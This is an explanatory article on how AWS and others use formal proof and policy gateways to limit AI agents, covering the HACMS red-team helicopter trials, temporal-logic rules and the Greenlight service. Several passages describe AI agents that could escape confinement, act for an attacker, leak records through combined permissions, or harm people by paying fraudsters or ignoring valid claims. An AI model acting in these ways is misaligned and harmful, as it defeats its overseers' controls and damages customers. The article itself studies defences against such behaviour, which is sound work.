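Cook's group at Amazon starts with what customers worry about and what engineers find hard to get right, and its partial proofs have been useful. Eric Brandwine, a senior AWS engineer, told Pavlus that he had challenged Cook on much of the early work. Small successes persuaded skeptics, such as catching a vulnerability in the service that manages customers' encryption keys. James Hamilton, another senior engineer, said Amazon's best experts and attackers alike had missed some of the bugs for years. Cook said that as the group proves more parts of AWS, the proofs of neighboring parts begin to connect.

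Fisher compared security to locking a house. Nobody wants a house that is impossible to break into, because anyone who lost the keys would have to buy another house. She said most software today has its doors and windows wide open, and that proving even basic properties is like closing and locking them.

Every proof also rests on assumptions, "all the way down" in Cook's phrase, so assurance never reaches 100%. Some assumptions are safe enough to ignore. Fisher pointed out that all the air in a room could in theory rush into one corner and suffocate everybody, but people still sit in rooms. Others need more care, especially assumptions about software that nobody has proved correct. When a program calls the operating system, for example, the prover can assume that the call might return anything, which is called demonic nondeterminism. A proof that succeeds under this assumption holds however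 the operating system behaves. If the proof fails, engineers can add an assumption about what the call returns, which makes the proof easier but weaker.

Cook was talking about ordinary software, but the method also suits agents. A language model is too large and irregular for anyone to predict every output, so a prover can treat it as a component that might send any request. The refund limit still holds under that assumption, so the gateway won't pass on a $700 refund whatever the model requests.

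### The helicopter experiment

Fisher's best evidence that this approach works came from HACMS, a DARPA program that ran from 2011 to 2016. Its researchers set out to protect a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size military helicopter that can also carry pilots. DARPA first had a red team of friendly hackers attack both aircraft as they were, and the team broke into both after about six weeks of study. Fisher said Boeing's engineers were quite surprised that the helicopter was hacked, though nobody was surprised about the quadcopter.

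The researchers then rebuilt the helicopter's software on the seL4 kernel, which divides a computer into partitions and guarantees that code in one can't interfere with another. They put the camera in a separate partition from the mission computer, which communicates with the ground, and the flight computer, which flies the aircraft. They also wrote a formal model of the whole design and used it to prove that a message from the ground could reach the mission computer only through an encrypted channel that verified the sender.

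The red team could put any code it liked in the camera partition. At the end of the program's second phase, it attacked the helicopter on the ground. At the end of the third, it tried to bring the helicopter down in flight, with two test pilots on board. The red team repeatedly crashed the camera partition, and the rest of the system restarted it. The pilots couldn't tell that they were flying the modified version.

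The red team failed even though it had followed the whole program and knew the design well. Several years later DARPA took the quadcopter to the hacker convention DEF CON, and nobody there broke in either. Failed attacks don't prove that no attack exists, but these were consistent with the proofs, and the same aircraft had been easy to hack before. Fisher said the flight was mostly a demonstration, since everyone in the program already expected it to go well. She also thought the helicopter was probably still vulnerable through its hardware, or to a rock thrown at its rotors.

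The camera partition resembles an agent behind a gateway. The researchers proved nothing about the code inside it, because the guarantee came from the barrier around it. But they had also analyzed the design to confirm that losing the camera would not endanger the flight. An agent is useful because it can do things that matter, so a company can rarely isolate it as completely as the camera.

### Several agents at once

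Customers had begun to ask Cook about systems in which many agents work together. He said that reasoning about them "looks a lot like" reasoning about microservices, the small programs that make up a large cloud service. His example was Amazon's storage service, S3, which provides strong consistency. This means that once a customer saves a new version of a file, everyone who opens it gets that version. With eventual consistency, some people might get the old version for a while. No microservice can guarantee strong consistency alone, so the proof has to cover how the microservices interact.

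Agents can likewise each obey their own limits and still break a rule together. If two agents each have a $3,000 cap on transfers, together they could send nearly $6,000. A company that wants a total limit of $3,000 has to state it as a property of the whole system, then divide the allowance between the agents or keep a shared count of what they send. Rely-guarantee reasoning, the standard way to handle this problem with threads, also suits agents.

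The comparison is imperfect because engineers can read a microservice's code and prove that it keeps its promise to the others, but they can't do this for a language model. The gateway or some other barrier therefore has to enforce an agent's promise. Matt Wood of PwC expected this need to grow. He told Pavlus that if agents build and manage other agents, companies will need a way to force consistency on them.

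### Limits on actions and limits on aims

Labenz asked whether proof could one day ensure that a highly capable AI would not hack its way out of confinement. Fisher thought formal methods would help anyone who was fully committed to containing such a system. Cook said his team was already working on isolation for AI, but he doubted that society would use the technology only to be safer. Every safety technology "just allows us to push even harder", he said, in the same way that people drive faster in safer cars. He had once worked for a company that moved device drivers into the kernel, where their faults could do more damage, because some games ran too slowly with the drivers outside it.

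Cook's objection is about incentives, and no theorem can resolve it. Proving that a barrier works doesn't oblige anyone to keep it. A company whose agent has issued refunds safely for a year may raise the limit from $500 to $5,000, or dismiss the people who used to review the refunds. The rule would still work perfectly, but the possible damage would be greater.

A proof about an agent's actions also doesn't show what its aims are. The refund limit holds whether the agent is trying to help customers, has misunderstood its job, or is controlled by an attacker, so nobody has to know the agent's aims to rely on the limit. But an agent with bad aims can still do harm within the limit, by paying $300 refunds to fraudsters.

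An agent can also do harm by doing nothing. A Cedar rule can stop a refund but can't make the agent issue one, so an agent that ignored every honest customer would never break the rule. Guaranteeing that every valid claim eventually gets a refund would require a different kind of proof, about what the agent will do. None of the tools Cook presented attempts to prove that an agent means well, which would require a precise definition of good intentions and a way to establish them from the model's inner workings.

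### Who decides the rules

Labenz also worried that agents might follow rules too consistently. At present, a manager can bend the rules for a long-serving employee who narrowly misses the conditions for family leave. Cook replied that rules need not all have the same rank. A system could use some only when it couldn't reach an answer otherwise, and the last rule could be to ask a person, as in "Steve agrees". Fisher noted that human judgment adds flexibility in some cases and bias in others.

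Cook preferred to change an unfair rule rather than quietly ignore it. A proof shows which rule led to a decision, so people know what to challenge. An organization could then replay its past chats under a proposed new rule to see whose answers would change.

Cook also imagined cities publishing their building rules in logic, so that anyone could get a reliable answer from a chatbot. Today, somebody who wants to build a small house in a backyard in Portland, Oregon, usually hires an architect who knows the city's rules on height and distance from the property line. Cook told Pavlus that his idea "democratizes, if you will, access to truth", which now favors people who can afford experts. "Truth" here means what the rules imply, so the chatbot could tell a homeowner what the city allows, provided that somebody had translated the zoning code correctly.

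In a January 2026 interview with Nihill for IT Brew, *AWS's Automated Reasoning Group has a way to fight AI hallucinations*, Cook said it is "still humans making decisions about what should be true and not true". He suggested that a travel-booking agent could supply an independently checkable record showing why its decisions were right. Such a record could show that a booking followed the traveler's rules, but not that the rules were sensible.

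Cook also told Nihill that some questions are beyond automated reasoning, such as whether an experimental idea in physics is true. His other example was the barber of Seville, who shaves all the men in town who don't shave themselves, and only those men. The barber breaks this rule whether or not he shaves himself. A solver can't determine who shaves him, but it can prove that no such barber exists. Finding contradictions is useful with real policies, because a prover can "prove" any answer from contradictory rules, such as those in the first translation of Ryanair's refund policy, so a tool has to find the contradiction before anyone can trust its verdicts.

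## Writing rules for agents: the interviews and forecasts of 2026

A gateway can enforce only rules somebody has written. In his 2026 interviews, Cook talked mostly about how people write those rules, agree on them and prove things about them. He named these as the three biggest challenges in his second interview with Werner Vogels, published in February.

Cook began with autoformalization, the automatic translation of ordinary language into formal logic. He wants people with no training in logic to be able to build and understand specifications.

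The next problem was getting people to agree on what the rules mean. Complex laws often contain contradictions that nobody notices until people try to settle on one interpretation. Cook gave the example of copyright law that covers only works from an author's own intellectual creation, yet also protects works that took no human creativity. Amazon had similar trouble defining exactly what its own access policies and virtual networks meant.

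The last challenge was the amount of computation needed to search for proofs. The problem is "NP-complete if you're lucky" and otherwise undecidable, so Cook expects scaling to remain hard. He had told The Cognitive Revolution that when an engineer renames a variable from x to y, the change can disturb a table deep inside the prover, and a proof that took three seconds then takes 400 or never finishes. Cloud software changes all the time, so teams also have to keep repairing their proofs. Cook sees progress from spreading the search across many machines and from having language models guide a prover that gets stuck.

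### Why the specification is the hardest part

Cook considers writing the specification harder than searching for the proof, as the rule "all data at rest is encrypted" shows. He said the rule probably doesn't hold if data that circulates around a network forever counts as "at rest", but the same software may pass if the term means stored on particular devices. A solver can't determine which definition is right, because that depends on what the people who wrote the rule were worried about.

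People also disagree about whether a violation matters. Cook said that if you show a bug to three engineers from the team, one will call it a bug and two will say it could never happen. Often the only way to settle the argument is to build an exploit. He has spent a lot of time on shuttle buses between office buildings, trying to get teams to agree on a specification.

A team can use a rule widely once people have agreed on it. Cook told Vogels that the AWS security team had rolled out an Amazon-wide analysis that follows data through whole services. It checks the encryption rule and others, such as "credentials are never logged".

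Engineers avoid most of the difficulty when they translate a program from Java to Rust or speed up an encryption routine, because the old program can serve as the specification. The proof has to show that the new program behaves the same way, which Cook called one of the easiest things to do in formal methods. The new program will also keep any mistakes in the old one.

### Agents do not fear jail

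Many organizations have managed without precise rules because they rely on what Cook calls "socio-technical mechanisms", procedures that put people at certain points to make decisions or raise standards. He told Software Engineering Daily in May that the police are one example. He said there are things he won't do because he doesn't want to go to jail, but agents "don't fear jail, whatsoever".

The host, Sean Falconer, suggested that the engineer who instructed the agent could go to jail instead. Cook replied that making a person responsible for all of an agent's output doesn't scale. Somebody with a thousand agents writing code would spend the whole day reading it and still miss things.

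Cook would rather have people define terms such as confidentiality, integrity and availability in logic. A tool could then check every command or program an agent produces before it runs. Companies could publish their definitions, copy good ones from each other and show them to auditors. *The Fundamentals Behind the Future of AI* (Young, 2026) reports that Cook had described a similar arrangement, with rules in Cedar, in a lecture at Columbia University on April 17.

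Cook also suggested replaying agents' past actions under a changed rule, as he had for chats. This works well for a single action but is less reliable for a long task, because an agent blocked at step 10 would have done something different at step 11, and the old record doesn't include that action.

As in his Fortune essay, Cook limited the method to questions with right or wrong answers, such as whether New York's building code requires sprinklers in a two-family house. He said judging a poem is harder, but he thinks the boundary is somewhat unclear because an argument in ordinary language may ultimately rest on chemistry, which is a formal system. He also knows the risk of pushing logic too far, and said that if somebody had put him on speech translation, he would have kept asking for one more year and never solved it.

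### One rule in temporal logic

Rules for agents often concern the order of events. In the Vogels interview, Cook gave the example of a rule that calls to two procedures, p() and q(), must strictly alternate. If p() records a manager's approval and q() makes a payment, the rule means that approvals and payments must alternate, starting with an approval.

If the two never happen at the same instant, three formulas in linear temporal logic express the rule:

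- *(not pay) until approve*
- *always (if pay, then next ((not pay) until approve))*
- *always (if approve, then next ((not approve) until pay))*

"Next" means "from the following step on". "A until B" here means that A stays true until B happens, or forever if B never happens, which logicians call "weak until".

The top formula forbids any payment before an approval. The middle one forbids another payment until there is a new approval, and the bottom one forbids another approval until there is a payment. The sequence *approve, pay, pay* breaks the middle formula at its last step. To block that payment, a gateway needs to store only which of the two events came last.

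This rule is precise, but it may not be what the company wants. A manager who approves two invoices in the morning would break it before the agent had paid anything. Removing the bottom formula doesn't solve the problem, because the agent could still make only one payment before needing another approval. The finance department probably wants payments never to outnumber approvals. Linear temporal logic can't count without limit, so it can't express that for an unlimited number of payments. The company would need a counter or a different formal language.

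None of the formulas requires the agent to pay anyone, either. That takes another rule:

- *always (if approve, then eventually pay)*

As with refunds, a gateway can't enforce this rule by blocking actions. However long a supplier has waited, the payment might still come, so there is never a moment when the agent has definitely broken the rule. Cook wants to show both that "bad things don't happen" and that "good things eventually do happen", but a gateway can ensure only the first.

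### Secure code from GPT-6 and Gemini 4

Cook expects language models to write much of the software that these rules govern. In the December 2025 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked whether GPT-6 and Gemini 4 would be "basically superhuman" at writing secure code the first time if developers made it a priority. Cook said yes, adding "I think we're there," and gave the same answer for Amazon's Nova models and open-weight models.

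The argument starts from training models on machine-checked proofs, which Cook had described in the keynote. Developers can also reward a model for writing code that comes with a proof. Cook's evidence was that AI had just solved open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Fisher agreed about the potential but stressed incentives, and wanted a good benchmark for secure code so that AI companies would compete on quality as well as quantity.

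Solving Erdős problems is weak evidence about security, because somebody has already stated exactly what to prove. "Secure" covers many properties, and a programmer or model can easily overlook one.

Both models now exist, but Amazon's own engineers still report gaps in what leading models can do. In the week of re:Invent 2026, AWS announced Project C2 ("Code Confidence"), which combines language models with automated reasoning to find rare bugs. Brooker (2026) reports in *Project C2*, written with his colleague Soonho Kong, that the technique found more than 800 such bugs in 22 popular open-source projects. AWS sent fixes to the maintainers and is also using the technique on its own databases and storage.

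Many of these bugs appear only when events happen in an unusual order. In Paxos, a method for getting several computers to agree on a value, the steps of one round among three machines can happen in more than 90,000 different orders, not counting cases where messages are lost. Neither a person nor a language model can consider them all. The bugs also cluster in code that handles failures, which rarely runs but matters most when something has gone wrong.

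Brooker and Kong wrote that, in their experience, agents couldn't diagnose and fix the problems that such bugs cause, even with frontier models, which they didn't name. They described the bugs as threats to reliability rather than security, so their finding doesn't refute Cook's forecast about security. But it does suggest that "we're there" was premature for correct code in general, because a model that can't find a timing bug in an existing program probably can't avoid writing one.

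Ordinary coding benchmarks may accept faulty code. Amazon Science's *BenchProofer* (2026) presents a tool that turns existing test suites into formal verification tasks, which catch faulty solutions that the tests would miss. A fair trial of Cook's forecast would apply similar checks to first drafts by GPT-6, Gemini 4 and skilled programmers, using the same security properties for all of them.

### A thousandfold gain in proof work

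Cook told Software Engineering Daily that Amazon once had five people who could operate theorem provers. He said agents let these people run thousands of proof searches at once, and he put the productivity gain at "1000X".

An expert can use agents to run a thousand searches without finishing a thousand times as many projects. Suppose that proof search takes up 90% of an expert's time and agents reduce that to zero. The other 10%, spent on the specification and assumptions, remains, so the expert can finish 10 times as many projects. For a thousandfold gain, the work that agents can't do must have taken no more than 0.1% of the expert's time before. This is hard to reconcile with Cook's view that the specification is the hardest part, unless agents speed up the specification work enormously too.

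The figure is more believable for the search alone, or where a specification already exists. AWS has spent ten years proving properties of its most critical software, and Cook told Vogels that the company can apply the same tools to changes that agents make. He told The Cognitive Revolution that models find proofs more easily when they can read a project's documentation and threat models along with its code.

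Proof is clearly spreading through Amazon's software, but the number of projects doesn't show how much more each specialist can do, because Amazon has also hired hundreds of specialists. Cook guessed in 2025 that the team behind Amazon's new hypervisor, the Nitro Isolation Engine, had about one proof expert for every engineer. Amazon has since described using Verus, a tool that checks Rust code against a specification, on key parts of the hypervisor (Parno, 2026, *Developing provably correct Rust code with Verus*). Computer Weekly's *AWS bets big on Lean programming language to bring mathematical guarantees* adds that Lean supports the proofs behind AgentCore Policy and SampCert, which protects privacy in a data-sharing service.

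Cook has stronger evidence from mathematics. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a famous problem about the geometry of optimization. Sophie Huiberts reported in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that it passed Lean's checks. AI had found a proof that the experts had not, a greater achievement than finding known proofs faster. But mathematicians had stated the conjecture precisely long before, whereas a company with a refund agent must first work out what it wants to prove.

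### Greenlight and the arithmetic of long tasks

AWS's largest attempt to help companies with that work is Greenlight, which turns their rules into enforced limits on agents. Matt Garman, the AWS chief executive, presented it at re:Invent 2026. According to Mzekandaba (2026), in *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, he argued that small errors add up, and said that an error rate of 0.1% over 1,000 loops gives "about a 35% success rate".

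The exact figure is slightly higher, since 0.999 to the power 1,000 is about 37%. The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single one ruins the task, so an agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better. On the same assumptions, to succeed in 99% of 1,000-step tasks, an agent could make only about one error in 100,000 steps.

Greenlight doesn't directly raise the success rate. It prevents damage by blocking forbidden actions, but the agent still has to find another way to finish the task, and Greenlight doesn't stop mistakes that break no rule.

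*AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (Pogorelec, 2026) explains that the service starts by denying an agent access to all tools and network destinations. The company's team allows particular connections and chooses material, such as procedures, security standards and logs of earlier tool calls, from which a language model drafts rules. Automated reasoning then checks for conflicting rules and for routes to resources that the agent shouldn't reach.

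The team can see which recorded calls a change would block before accepting it, much like the replay Cook described in May. Greenlight sends the approved rules to the AgentCore gateway or Strands Box, an open-source sandbox for agents. Both enforce the rules outside the agent's software, as AgentCore Policy already did.

The analyst Frank Dickson said in CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) that the real advance is the checking Greenlight does before a rule takes effect. A solver searches through the possible orders of tool calls for one that breaks a rule. It can also find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as permission to read customer records and permission to email outsiders, which together could let an agent leak the records. With 20 tools there are 3.2 million possible sequences of five calls, far more than a tester could try.

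Dickson praised AWS for documenting what these proofs assume. Greenlight assumes that a tool's report is true, so if an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't catch the error. A rule written for one spelling of a value misses other spellings. The access check covers only the gateway that the customer names and doesn't check whether the agent can reach another. Some questions also go unanswered.

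Greenlight is still in preview. One early user, the mortgage technology company LoanLogics, wants its agents to follow the thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. Millward (2026) reported in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told AWS's business partners that customers "need your help" to put such tools in place. Part of that help is establishing the rules, so the difficulty Cook described remains even when a language model writes the first draft of them.

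### Platzer's objection

André Platzer, a computer scientist at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, said in IEEE Spectrum's *AWS Greenlight Uses Formal Logic to Constrain AI Agents* that nobody can ever be sure a translation from English into logic is right, and that the rule itself may be mistaken.

No proof can show that an English rule was translated correctly into logic, because a proof connects statements in logic and an English sentence has no single formal meaning to compare with the formula. "Every payment needs an approval" might mean that approvals and payments alternate, or only that payments never outnumber approvals. Even if several models translate the sentence the same way, its author may have meant something else. Mzekandaba quotes Garman as saying that the logic proves there is "no chance of misinterpretation". That claim is too strong because, although the finished formula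 has one meaning, the rule may have been misinterpreted when the formula was written.

A mistaken rule is a problem even if the translation is perfect. Dickson told CBINEWS that mathematics can prove that a rulebook is consistent, but not that it is the right one.

Cook has never disputed Platzer's point. He told The Cognitive Revolution that even after he and an expert in the field have run out of examples to correct, they can only "hope" that they have the right specification. AWS tells users of its Bedrock checks that they can review the generated rules to confirm that the system captured their intent. Correcting examples and reviewing rules make a mistake less likely but don't rule it out.

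Cook's better reply is that a written rule gives people something specific to dispute. Someone or something has to interpret the company's policy either way. If the policy is only part of an agent's instructions, the model interprets it anew for each request, and people may never learn how. A formula fixes one interpretation, which people can test on unusual cases and correct for everyone at once. Cook told Software Engineering Daily that customers' complaints can show a company that its rules were wrong, and that this is "fairly common" when a written policy first goes into an AI system.

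That reply works best for rules that are too strict. A customer who is wrongly refused a refund will probably complain, but one who is wrongly given a refund probably won't, so the gateway will keep allowing the same mistake until somebody checks the accounts.
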